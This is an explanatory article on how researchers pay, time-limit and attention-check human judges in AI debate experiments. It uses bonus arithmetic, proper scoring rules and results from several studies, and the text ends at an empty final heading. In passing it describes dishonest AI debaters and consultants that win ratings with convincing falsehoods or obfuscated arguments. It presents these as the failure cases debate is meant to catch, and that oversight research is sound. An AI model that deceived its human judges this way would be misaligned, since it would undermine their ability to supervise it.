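# Paying human judges of AI debates: bonuses, time limits, attention checks and judge effort

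## What a debate judge does and why effort matters

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that a person cannot check alone. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human judge who knows less than either of them decides which answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Researchers have since tested it with hired judges, from university students paid by the hour to people recruited online for 15 minutes. These experiments all assume that judges make a real effort to weigh the arguments. Whether they do depends partly on how researchers pay them, limit their time and check their attention.

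Debate was proposed for tasks where people can't judge an AI system's work on their own. On an easy task, a person can show the system what to do. On a harder one, such as making a robot do a backflip, the person can still tell a good attempt from a bad one. On still harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its objection might be wrong, and then someone has to object to the objection. In a debate, this exchange continues until the remaining dispute is one the human can settle.

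In a debate, two AI systems see the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit. The judge then reads the exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debate is zero-sum, and each system learns in training to win.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no reply, Bali wins. Each debater looks for the line of argument most damaging to the other, and the judge follows that one line to its end without comparing beaches, prices or climates.

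Debate relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, the best way to win is to tell the truth convincingly. The theoretical support is an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. A judge who can do only quick checks, working with a single adviser, can settle questions whose answers come with a quickly checkable proof (the class NP). With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle anything a computer could solve in a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took (the class PSPACE, which is believed to be much larger). Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes lie below some enormous number. She must also state the count for the lower half of the range, and the judge subtracts to get her count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of these counts is false too, and her opponent,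 Bob, says which. They keep halving the range until they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime. Before that test, the judge only has to add and subtract.

The judge in this proof has limited powers but makes no mistakes, as Irving and colleagues acknowledge. Human judges get bored, and they may side with what they already believed. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether people can judge debates well, and in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) asked social scientists to help. They suggest that debate could extend the reach of a strong judge and magnify the biases of a weak one, perhaps with a threshold of ability in between, though they call the threshold only an intuition. A language model can also be the judge, as in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), where the model marks each debater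 correct or incorrect and attaches a confidence. That is cheaper, but it doesn't show how well people judge, and in the original proposal people's verdicts supply the training signal. Irving and colleagues expected human time to run short and suggested training a model to predict the verdicts. If the verdicts it trained on were careless, the model would learn to repeat their mistakes, and the debaters would learn to exploit them.

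### The standard experiment

Debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can look up, but an experimenter must know the answer to score a judge. The judge must not know it, and the wrong answer has to be plausible enough to defend. Irving and Askell add that the debaters must know more than the judge, that the full case for the truth must be too long to fit into the debate, and that the judge must have some facts to check. Current AI systems can meet these conditions without being cleverer than the judge. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see, so that they know more instead of thinking better.

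Most experiments with human judges create this gap with *QuALITY*, a reading-comprehension dataset by Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021). Its texts run from about 1,500 to 6,000 words. Freelance writers read each text in full and wrote four-option questions about it, and other annotators, reading without a time limit, settled the correct answers by majority vote. Debate researchers mostly use the hard half of the questions, which most readers got wrong when they had only 45 seconds to search the text and answer. They keep the correct answer and the wrong answer that careful readers picked as the best distractor. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used only questions about science-fiction stories that every untimed annotator had answered correctly. The stories are mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, and few judges will have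 come across them.

The debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only the question, the two answers and what the debaters write. A dishonest debater could answer every point by inventing a different plot, so debaters may quote the story, and software checks the quotations. In the version by Khan and colleagues, the program looks for the exact words in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitals, and labels the quotation verified or unverified. Judges are told to trust only verified quotations. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, capped quotations at 250 characters per speech, so a round of debate could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story.

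Judges do different things besides reading, depending on the study. Khan and colleagues ran one form of debate in which the judge gets a finished transcript and another in which the judge can comment or ask questions after each round. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges also stated a probability for each answer on every turn and decided whether to stop or hear another round. A judge's effort is the time and attention that goes into reading, checking the quotations against the claims, asking questions and asking for more rounds.

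Some earlier work on the same stories let the judge look at the passage for a short time, a difference noted in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used detective stories with a known culprit instead of QuALITY. Its judges learned about the case only from the two debaters, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect.

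The usual outcome measure is judge accuracy, the share of judgments that pick the answer marked correct. With two answers to choose from, random guessing scores about 50%, so that is the baseline. The practical maximum is a little below 100%, because some questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked correct, and a sensible judgment on one of those can count as an error.

Judges' accuracy in debate means little without a baseline, and the usual baseline is consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser, the consultant, who argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. Michael and colleagues, who introduced it, designed it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used method that trains a model to produce outputs people rate highly. An adviser who knows more than the rater can earn a good rating with a convincing falsehood,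 so in consultancy half of the advisers are made to argue for the wrong answer. A judge who believes every consultant, or none of them, scores 50%. Doing better takes some skill at telling which consultants are lying, without an opponent's help. To keep the comparison fair, both teams let a consultant write twice as much per round as a single debater, so that the judge has the same amount to read.

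### Three ways to a wrong verdict

Sometimes a judge picks the wrong answer because the fact that would have settled the question never came out in the debate. This is a failure of the protocol, meaning the rules of the exchange between debaters and judge, or of how the debaters argued under it. The honest debater may have overlooked the best quotation, or the debate may have ended before anyone could answer a lie. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a more worrying version called obfuscated arguments, in which the dishonest debater builds a long chain of steps that both debaters know contains a mistake, but neither can say where it is. Irving and Askell give a more ordinary example from their own informal trials, a debate on a question in theoretical computer science. A layperson who sat in on it misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater couldn't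 tell what the layperson was thinking, so never corrected the misunderstanding. Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout the next debate.

In other cases the judge reads the deciding fact carefully but lacks the ability to see what it proves. Irving and colleagues worried in particular about belief bias, the habit of rating an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion, and about debates too long to keep in mind even when each step is easy to check. Liu and colleagues designed their debates to test for weaknesses of this kind by giving one side extra jargon, padding, fallacies or an early framing that favoured its suspect.

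Other judges would have seen the point if they had read it, but they skim the last two speeches or click on the answer that sounded better at the start.

These causes are hard to tell apart after the fact. Michael and colleagues went through the transcripts of debates that ended in wrong verdicts and tagged each one with its likely causes. Their tag "judge inattentiveness" covers cases where the judge did not catch a clear argument from the honest debater, but a transcript can't show whether the judge failed to understand the argument or never read it. Another tag covers judges who ended the debate after a single round, and it is similarly unclear whether they wanted to be finished or thought the matter was settled.

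An invented case shows how little an accuracy figure can say about this. A laboratory runs several hundred debates with hired judges and finds an accuracy of 62%. Let *p* be the share of debates in which the transcript contains enough to settle the question, *a* the chance that an attentive judge recognises it, and *e* the share of verdicts that judges reach after reading attentively. Where any of the three is missing, the judge guesses and is right half the time. Then

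$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p\,a\,e$$

and 62% means that the product of the three is 0.24. Very different laboratories could get that number:

| What is wrong | *p* | *a* | *e* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The protocol: few debates bring out the deciding fact | 0.24 | 1 | 1 | 62% |
| Ability: attentive judges rarely see its force | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 62% |
| Effort: few judges read attentively | 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 62% |
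| Some of each | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 62% |

If the protocol is the problem, the laboratory should redesign the debate, and paying the judges more would not help. If effort is the problem, the debate may be working perfectly, and a report that debate barely beats a coin toss would be badly wrong about the method. Knowing *e* would help the laboratory tell these cases apart, whereas running more debates would only make the 62% estimate more precise. If the laboratory could establish that half the verdicts followed an attentive reading, as in the last row, it could calculate that attentive judges were right 74% of the time. It would still have to separate *p* from *a*, for instance by giving the same transcripts to judges of proven skill.

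Researchers who cannot measure effort can try to hold it fixed, and this is partly why they compare debate with consultancy. Suppose that *p* times *a* is 0.8 in debate and 0.5 in consultancy, so that fully attentive judges would score 90% and 75%. If only half the verdicts in each group follow an attentive reading, the scores fall to 70% and 62.5%. Debate still scores higher, but by only half the true margin, so the experiment needs more judges to detect the difference. But if the consultancy judges work harder, with 90% of their verdicts attentive against 50% for debate, consultancy scores 72.5% against debate's 70% and appears to be the better method.

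The formula can overstate the benefit of effort because it assumes that a judge who misses the truth is guessing, but a skilled liar can also convince an attentive judge of the wrong answer. When the dishonest side has the more persuasive case, careful readers will score below 50%, worse than people clicking at random. Getting judges to try harder therefore raises accuracy only if debates lead attentive readers to the right answer more often than the wrong one, which is what these experiments are meant to test.

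### Four levers on effort

The study by Liu and colleagues uses every kind of method researchers have for encouraging judges to make an effort, including the amount of pay. Its participants, recruited through the online platform Prolific, received $4.50 for a session the researchers expected to last 15 minutes, or $18 an hour. A decent rate may attract better judges and earn some goodwill, but judges who get the same sum however carefully they work have no financial reason to read the last speech closely.

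Two studies with the same average hourly cost can differ completely in what the payment depends on. The simplest option is an accuracy bonus. Liu and colleagues, for example, paid judges an extra $0.50 for picking the side that accused the real culprit. A scoring rule is finer-grained, because it turns the judge's stated probability and the true answer into a score or payment. Where nobody knows the true answer, payment can depend on agreement with other judges.

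Researchers can also impose effort, or at least the visible part of it. Liu and colleagues required judges to read the speeches in order, spend a minimum time on each one and mark it as read before the next appeared. Judges took a comprehension check on the story after giving their verdict. The researchers excluded anyone who failed it or who had read faster than 400 words a minute. A minimum time ensures that the text was on the screen, but not that the judge read it. A maximum time or a cap on the transcript's length limits how much effort even a willing judge can make.

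Judges can also have reasons to try that don't depend on pay. Michael and colleagues paid by the hour regardless of score, and relied on a leaderboard that ranked judges by their average score. Twelve of their nineteen participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, came from a university debate team and presumably liked arguing. Everyone also learned the correct answer after each debate. Such feedback is hard to classify because it can both motivate judges and teach them to judge better. Khan and colleagues withheld it after the initial training to avoid such learning effects, while Liu and colleagues gave it once, in a practice round before the real debate.

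Liu and colleagues gave all their judges the same wage, bonus, waiting times and practice. This suits their question, which was about rhetoric, but it means the study can't show what effect the fifty cents had.

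## Flat pay and accuracy bonuses

Flat pay is a fixed sum, per task or per hour, that a judge gets whatever the verdict. An accuracy bonus is an extra payment for picking the correct answer. Flat pay per task rewards finishing quickly, because a judge who clicks an answer after one minute earns as much as one who studies the debate for fifteen. Flat pay per hour removes the reward for rushing, but it gives a judge with nothing better to do a reason to work slowly. An accuracy bonus rewards a correct verdict whether the judge reached it by reading carefully, guessing or searching the web.

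### What the money alone makes worthwhile

Suppose a judge cares only about money and time. She has read part of a debate and is deciding whether to read the next speech. The flat payment is hers either way, so it drops out of the decision. Reading on pays her if

$$B \times \Delta p > w \times t$$

where *B* is the bonus, Δ*p* is the gain she expects in her chance of picking the correct answer, *t* is the time the speech takes, and *w* is what her time is worth to her per hour.

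Liu and colleagues offered judges $4.50 for about 15 minutes, or $18 an hour, plus $0.50 for the right verdict. If a judge values her time at that rate, a second is worth half a cent to her, and so is each percentage point of accuracy. A judge with no idea who committed the crime already has a 50% chance of the bonus, so becoming certain is worth $0.25, or 50 seconds of her time. A speech that takes her from 60% to 70% is worth five cents, or 10 seconds.

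In fifty seconds, a judge reading at 400 words a minute, the speed above which Liu and colleagues discarded a judge's answers, gets through about 330 words. The transcripts used by Khan and colleagues could run to 900 words. Reading that many at the same speed takes two and a quarter minutes and costs the judge about 68 cents of time, so a fifty-cent bonus wouldn't cover it even if reading made her certain of the answer. If she expects two more minutes of reading to raise her chance of being right by 10 percentage points, the bonus has to exceed $6 to make those minutes worth her time, which is more than the whole session pays.

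A judge can also earn most of the money without reading anything. One who guesses can expect $4.75 from the session, and one who is always right gets $5.00, about 5% more. Speed affects hourly pay far more than accuracy does. If nothing stopped the guesser from finishing in five minutes, she would make $57 an hour, compared with $20 for a judge who is always right and takes the full fifteen minutes.

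These figures assume that the judge's time is worth $18 an hour, which may be too high for many people online. For someone who would otherwise earn $9 an hour, all the reading times double, so being certain of the answer is worth 100 seconds of her time, which is still not enough to finish a 900-word transcript.

A larger bonus would help only with judges who think they have something to learn. The gain in the formula is the one the judge expects, and she has to estimate it before reading the speech. If she feels sure after the opening statements, she expects no gain, and a bonus of any size won't make her read on. This is a particular problem in debate because the useful moments often come late. A dishonest debater can open with a convincing story whose flaws become clear only when the opponent answers it. Judges who believe the story may see little reason to read that answer, even though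 they need it most.

### Why judges read on anyway

Many crowd judges do more work than the calculation predicts. Taken literally, it implies that they would skip nearly everything. In the study by Liu and colleagues, 242 of the 369 judges wrote an optional explanation of their reasoning after giving their verdicts, even though the bonus depended only on the verdict.

Reputation probably accounts for some of this. Liu and colleagues recruited on Prolific, where researchers approve or reject each submission and each participant has an approval rate from past studies. They admitted only people with a rate of 100%. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, required 95% and reviewed every submission by hand before approving it. A rejected participant loses the fee and may no longer qualify for studies that require a high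 approval rate.

The loss from rejection can easily outweigh the bonus. If skimming carries a 10% risk of rejection, avoiding that risk is worth $0.45 on a $4.50 fee, or 90 seconds of time at $18 an hour, before counting any work lost later. That is nearly twice what the bonus pays for going from a guess to certainty. However, researchers have little ground for rejecting someone over an honest wrong verdict, and they look for failed checks and implausible speed. The threat therefore gives judges a reason to read enough to look attentive, but it may not encourage the difficult last step of weighing one argument against another. Neither team measured how much the fear of rejection contributed.

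Judges hired for longer have more reason to keep the researchers satisfied, even if no single verdict affects their fee, because they have more paid work to lose. The 30 judges whom Khan and colleagues recruited through Pareto, a platform that finds annotators by referral, worked more than a thousand hours in total, an average of over 30 hours each.

Enforced waiting also changes the calculation. If the button for the next speech stays locked for forty seconds, a judge loses no time by reading while she waits. She only has to concentrate and give up whatever she might have done in another browser tab, and a small bonus might be enough to persuade her. Liu and colleagues locked each speech for a minimum time, so the 50-second figure understates what their bonus could do. Their judges were also solving detective puzzles, which some people do for fun.

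### What debate experiments have paid

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) also recruited on Prolific. Its 68 judges, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, assessed factual claims about the disease after questioning either two debaters or a single consultant. The table compares the study's arrangements with those of the other human-judge experiments since 2023. A dash marks a missing figure, not a zero.

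| Experiment | Source of judges | Work | Base pay | Bonus | What the bonus depended on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | 12 of 19 from a university debate team | Repeated debates | Hourly wage | None for accuracy | Not applicable |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Pareto | Over 1,000 hours in all | – | – | – |
| Rahman and colleagues, 2025 | Prolific | Several tasks of about 11 minutes | – | – | – |
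| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Prolific | One session of about 15 minutes | $4.50 | $0.50 | Correct verdict |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Prolific | One debate or consultancy | Average of £10.40 to £19.63 an hour, by condition | In some cases | Not stated |

The table doesn't isolate the effect of a bonus. Michael and colleagues paid no bonus for accuracy and Liu and colleagues paid fifty cents, but the two studies also used different judges, stories and debate formats, any of which could explain a difference in accuracy.

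### Unequal pay in a comparison of debate and consultancy

Differences in pay within a single experiment are a bigger problem, because readers tend to attribute the outcome to whatever the researchers meant to vary rather than to pay. The experiment by Carro and colleagues has this problem.

The experiment tested whether debate can correct what people already believe. The team wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so constrained an existing market. The false one is that the government funded exploratory research into such flights and later decided they weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, each argued for one statement in three turns of at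 most 100 words. In other experiments, debaters have an advantage over the judge because they can read a passage the judge can't see. Here, the model's general knowledge was supposed to provide that advantage.

Each participant judged one question. Participants first said which of two general claims they believed, for example whether humans have built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers used these answers to sort the judges into roughly equal groups with correct and mistaken starting beliefs. Participants then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After reading the debate or talking to a consultant, they answered an attention check and chose again. Because the researchers had each judge's answer from before the debate, they could distinguish learning from prior knowledge. They also told participants not to consult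 the internet, chatbots or books, which was sensible because a search could settle the question in seconds.

The experiment had five conditions. Some judges took part in a consultancy, and others read a debate and then answered the same question again. A third group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, to test whether the correction carried over. In the last two conditions, judges read a debate, gave a verdict, discussed it with either other participants or two language models, and then answered a final time. The researchers recruited about 690 people and kept 507.

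| Condition | Average pay per hour | Correct before | Correct after debate or consultancy | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | £11.48 | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | £16.93 | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a related question | £19.63 | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with people | £17.50 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with language models | £10.40 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

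Of these changes, only the rise in the plain debate condition is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Carro and colleagues also grouped judges who had read the same debate into threes and took a majority vote. The vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence gave 45.8% and 65.3%. Language models that judged debates on the same questions improved less reliably. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%.

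In the plain debate condition, 19 of the 54 judges who started with the wrong statement switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who started with the right statement switched to the wrong one. In consultancy, 16 of 39 moved from wrong to right and 18 of 41 moved from right to wrong, which is roughly what would happen if many judges followed a consultant who is correct half the time. Consultancy also raised judges' average confidence more, from 57 to 73, compared with 58 to 68 in debate. A judge who has become more confident without becoming more accurate will see less reason to ask another question, whatever the bonus.

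The comparison between the two groups is weaker evidence than the comparison within each group. The debate judges finished nine points ahead of the consultancy judges (53 right out of 92 against 39 out of 80), but in a simple test of two proportions, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in four. The debate group also started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Rahman and colleagues found a gap in the same direction, with judges right in 70.1% of 448 debate sessions and 60.0% of 448 consultancy sessions.

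Pay complicates the comparison further because the debate judges, who were more accurate, also earned 47% more, averaging £16.93 an hour against £11.48 for the consultancy judges. Carro and colleagues say they adjusted pay during the study as their estimates of the task's length changed, and to get people to turn up promptly for the group sessions. Some participants also received bonuses, but the researchers don't say what for. If the bonuses were for accuracy and went mainly to people in the debate conditions, those judges had a reason to try harder that the consultancy judges lacked.

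Average hourly pay depends on how long judges take, so it can differ between groups even when the researchers offer both the same fee. If both groups had received £3, debate judges who finished in about 10.6 minutes would have earned £16.93 an hour, and consultancy judges who took about 15.7 minutes would have earned £11.48. The difference in time could therefore explain the whole gap. Consultancy judges plausibly took longer because they had to exchange messages with the consultant, while debate judges read a finished transcript.

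How the gap affects the comparison depends on its cause. If the researchers offered debate judges a higher fee, it could have attracted more careful people, especially if the conditions appeared on the platform as separate studies at separate rates, and that would bias the comparison in favor of debate. If the fees were equal and consultancy took longer, the consultancy judges spent more time on the task and still failed to improve, so it would be hard to argue that debate won because its judges worked harder. Debate judges may also have hurried, in which case debate might have done even better with more patient judges.

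In three of the conditions, judges did the same task up to their second verdict, reading a debate alone and then answering the same question again. Accuracy rose by 16 points among those earning £16.93 an hour and 11 points among those earning £17.50, but only 4 points among those earning £10.40. This pattern would be consistent with higher pay leading to closer reading. But the hourly figures for the discussion conditions presumably include time spent in discussion after that verdict, so they are a poor guide to how the judges felt about the pay while reading. The groups also started at different levels of accuracy, and with about a hundred judges in each, the differences could be due to chance. The fee offered and the median completion time for each condition would help considerably in interpreting these results.

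### Pay in other studies of people working with AI

Related studies often report pay incompletely too. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers, published up to November 2023, in which crowd workers made decisions with the help of an AI system. Most of these studies used tasks such as forecasting or classification, without opposing debaters, but they also had to get strangers to take a decision seriously for a few dollars.

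Of the 97 papers, 88 describe some component of the pay. Kaur and colleagues report that 47 of these mention both base pay and a bonus, 41 mention only base pay, and 5 mention only a bonus, but those figures add up to 93. They also count 83 papers with base pay and 52 with a bonus, which means that 36 mention only base pay and 5 mention only a bonus, for the correct total of 88. The figure of 41 is probably the number of papers that mention only one of the two components. They also say that 8 papers mention no incentives, which leaves one of the 97 unaccounted for.

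After the correction, 59% of the papers that describe pay report a bonus, most often for performance, which was usually measured by accuracy. The researchers mostly chose the amounts by rule of thumb and rarely explained them. The share of pay that depended on performance varied widely. In one study, participants got $1 for taking part and another $5 if they were right more than 65% of the time, so the share was five-sixths of the possible earnings. For the debate judges of Liu and colleagues, the share was one-tenth.

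The structure of a bonus matters as well as its size. A threshold like the 65% one strongly motivates people who are close to it, but not those who feel sure of reaching it or sure of missing it. Another study in the review paid 5 cents for each correct prediction and deducted 2 cents for each wrong one. In the formula, the incentive depends on the difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer, here 7 cents, so this scheme gives the same incentive as a 7-cent bonus with no penalty and costs the researcher less. Kaur and colleagues add that people tend to feel losses more keenly than gains, which might strengthen the effect, but they warn that harsh penalties could drive participants away.

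An accuracy bonus works only if judges know its terms and believe them. Only 5 of the 97 papers discuss how the researchers explained the pay to participants. In one, the researchers covered the scheme in a tutorial and tested people on it before they began. In another, they promised $2 to at least the top half of participants and then paid it to everyone. Effort depends on the promise, so a judge who never noticed the bonus has no more reason to read than one on flat pay.

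Kaur and colleagues recommend that researchers decide which behaviour they want before choosing a bonus, then report the base rate, the reasons for it, how the bonus works, and the mean and median earnings. Where careful reading matters, they suggest paying for correct answers to comprehension questions. For a debate judge, this would be a much stronger incentive to read, per dollar, than a bonus for correct verdicts. If a four-option question about the last speech carries a fifty-cent bonus, a judge who skipped the speech has a 25% chance of earning it, and one who read it is almost sure to. Reading therefore adds about 37 cents to the judge's expected pay, equal to 75 seconds of work at $18 an hour. The same bonus for a correct verdict would justify only 10 seconds on a speech that raises the chance of a correct verdict by ten percentage points. The drawback is that a judge can earn the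 comprehension bonus by remembering what a debater claimed, without working out whether it was true.

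## Payment by scoring rule

An accuracy bonus pays a judge the same amount whether she is 51% or 99% sure of the answer she picks. If she is 80% sure, the bonus gives her no reason to read a speech that could only move her to 70% or 90%, because she would pick the same answer either way. A scoring rule bases her pay on the probability she states as well as the side she picks.

Judges' stated probabilities are useful for research as well as for setting pay. Accuracy counts a lucky guess and a well-founded verdict equally, but probabilities can distinguish them. Probabilities also show whether judges are calibrated, meaning that they are right about 80% of the time when they say 80%. In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael described one goal of debate research as a judge calibrated well enough to avoid serious mistakes.

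### Why an honest probability pays best

The obvious formula, paying a judge in proportion to the probability she gave to the correct answer, rewards exaggeration. Suppose researchers pay her $1 times that probability, and she is 80% sure of A. If she reports 80%, she has an 80% chance of earning 80 cents and a 20% chance of earning 20 cents, or 68 cents on average. If she reports 100%, she has an 80% chance of earning $1, or 80 cents on average.

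A scoring rule is proper if no other report gives the judge a higher expected score than her true probability, and strictly proper if every other report gives her a lower one. Debate researchers can choose from many strictly proper rules, of which the logarithmic and the quadratic are the best known. Writing *p* for the probability the judge gave to the answer that turns out to be correct, the formulas are

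$$S_{\log} = \log_2 p \qquad\qquad S_{\text{quad}} = 1-(1-p)^2$$

A judge who was certain and right scores 0 under the logarithmic rule, one who gave the correct answer a 50% chance scores −1, and one who gave it a 10% chance scores −3.32. The same three judges score 1, 0.75 and 0.19 under the quadratic rule. To convert either score into dollars, researchers can multiply it by a positive number and add a constant without changing the judge's incentive to report honestly.

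To see why honesty is optimal, let *q* be the judge's real probability for A and *r* the one she reports. Under the quadratic rule, her expected score works out as

$$1 - q(1-q) - (q-r)^2$$

Her report appears only in the last term, a penalty equal to the square of the difference between her report and her belief. The penalty is zero only if she reports *q*. Under the logarithmic rule, her expected score is *q* log₂ *r* + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *r*). Raising the report slightly increases the first term by an amount proportional to *q*/*r* and decreases the second by an amount proportional to (1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*). These amounts are equal when *r* equals *q*, where her expected score is highest. A judge who is 80% sure expects −0.722 if she reports 80%, −0.786 if she reports 90%, and −0.759 if she reports 70%.

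An accuracy bonus is also proper, but only weakly. If researchers asked for a probability and paid a bonus whenever the judge put more than half on the correct answer, she would earn the same by saying 60%, 80% or 99%, so she couldn't gain by lying but would have no reason to be precise.

### Michael and colleagues' leaderboard

Michael and colleagues scored their judges with the logarithmic rule and deducted a small amount for each extra round:

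$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

Here *p* is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and *t* is the number of times she chose to continue. The deduction, called the turn penalty, doesn't change her incentive to report honestly, because the number of rounds is already fixed when she gives her final probability.

Judges earned an hourly wage, so the score affected only their place on the leaderboard. People defending correct answers and people defending incorrect ones had separate leaderboards. A bar graph beside the transcript showed each judge the score she would get for her current probabilities if either answer proved correct.

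Each session began with the judge stating her probabilities, almost always close to even, before anyone had argued. In a debate, the debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and after each round both could see the judge's new probabilities. Michael and colleagues argue that the rule gives her no reason to misstate her beliefs during the session. But only the final probabilities are scored, so a judge can pretend to be unsure without lowering her score if she thinks this will draw out a better argument.

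The 19 participants included the student debaters, six members of the research team and a master's student with experience of Jewish legal argument. From February to August 2023 they completed 413 sessions, in which human judges assessed arguments made by either people or GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI.

| Condition | Sessions | Accuracy | Average rounds | Bits gained per round | Average score |
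|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.09 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.01 | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.00 | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.01 | −1.16 |

With human advocates, judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy. A difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the two were equally good. Judges in human debates came within 8.5 points of the researchers' estimated ceiling of 92.5%, which allows for questions with disputable answers. With GPT-4 as the advocate, debate and consultancy did not differ significantly. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. Judges facing a dishonest GPT-4 were right in 87% of sessions, more often than when it argued for the truth.

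The researchers did not randomly assign sessions to conditions. They added consultancy in June and AI debaters in July, after many participants had months of practice with human debate, and the pool of participants also changed. The ten-point advantage remained statistically significant after adjusting for who was judging, but barely (p = 0.049). The judges also varied widely in skill. The best two judged 36 human debates between them and were right in all of them, and everyone in the top half reached at least 90% accuracy. All the judges worked under the same scoring rule and the same kind of hourly pay, so the incentive scheme can't explain these differences.

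The fifth column measures how far each round moved judges towards the truth. A judge who goes from 50% to 100% on the correct answer has gained one bit, and one who goes from 50% to 60% has gained about a quarter of a bit. Human debates averaged 0.09 bits a round, at least nine times the average in any other condition.

The average scores are worse than the accuracy figures suggest. A judge who skips the session and reports 50% scores exactly −1. In every condition except human debate, the average judge scored lower than that, despite picking the right answer about three times in four. Michael and colleagues attribute this to the turn penalty. In human consultancy, however, the penalty for four rounds was at most 0.20, so the average without it would still have been about −1.04. If the judges had reported 74% every time and been right 74% of the time, they would have averaged −0.83 before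 the penalty. Most of the remaining gap comes from judges who were very confident in a wrong answer, which the logarithmic rule penalizes heavily. Misplaced confidence therefore lowered their scores at least as much as the extra rounds did.

### When another round is worth its cost

The turn penalty gives the judge a decision after every round. If she is 90% sure and stops, her expected score is

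$$0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 = -0.469$$

At 92%, the same calculation gives −0.402. A round that raises her confidence from 90% to 92% therefore improves her expected score by 0.067, which is more than the 0.05 penalty for the round. Michael and colleagues used an example like this to set the penalty, expecting judges to continue until they were either very confident or fairly sure that more debate wouldn't help.

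The example makes continuing look more attractive than it is. A judge who knew that the next round would take her from 90% to 92% could say 92% now. The round is valuable because she doesn't know whether it will strengthen or weaken her view. Suppose it is equally likely to move her up or down by five points. Her expected score after the round is then −0.448, an improvement of only 0.021, so she should stop. Another round is worthwhile only if it is likely to move her by about 7.5 points either way. For a judge at 50%, the movement must be about 13 points. At 99.5%, no further round is worthwhile, because even one that was sure to settle the question would raise her expected score by less than 0.05.

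In human debates, judges gained an average of 0.09 bits a round, more than the penalty of 0.05. In the other conditions, the average gain was smaller than the penalty, yet judges stayed for about four rounds, compared with fewer than three in human debates. Some of those decisions to continue may have been sensible, since a judge who is still in doubt has reason to hope that the next round will be better than the last. Still, the judges don't seem to have followed the scoring incentive closely. In feedback sessions, the team advised them to consider the scoring rule and end uninformative AI sessions with low confidence. That advice improves a judge's score but lowers her accuracy, because someone who stops at 50% confidence will be wrong half the time.

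In human debates, judges who reached the wrong verdict had often stopped too soon. In a quarter of these mistakes, the judge decided after a single round, before either debater could answer the other's first reply. In another 8%, the judge ended the debate as soon as she changed her mind, so nobody could challenge her new reasoning. The researchers also tagged 38% of the mistakes with judge inattentiveness, and one debate could carry several tags. These shares come from only about 24 mistaken verdicts.

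Michael and colleagues suggest that judging another round took time and effort, which they had not accounted for when they set the penalty. Reading did take effort, but the judges were paid by the hour, so another round also earned them more money. And if effort made them stop, it is odd that they continued longest with consultancies, which they described as considerably harder to judge.

Overconfidence could also explain the early endings. When judges in human debates said they were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time. A judge who says 97% but has an 88% chance of being right would expect to gain only 0.19 points from becoming certain of the answer, less than she would lose by reading four more rounds. Her true expected gain is 0.65 points, because she underestimates her chance of being wrong and taking a large loss. She therefore stops too early even if she is happy to keep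 reading.

The best remedy depends on which explanation is right. The researchers propose either making judges wait at least one more round after the opening round or after a change of mind, or raising the reward for a correct verdict. They tested neither. Doubling the reward while keeping the penalty the same would lower the movement that a judge at 90% needs from about 7.5 points to 5.5, which should help if she is weighing the benefit of a round against the effort of reading it. It would do much less for a judge who wrongly believes the matter is settled. The compulsory round would show both judges the opponent's answer, though neither would have to read it carefully.

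### What each rule buys for the same money

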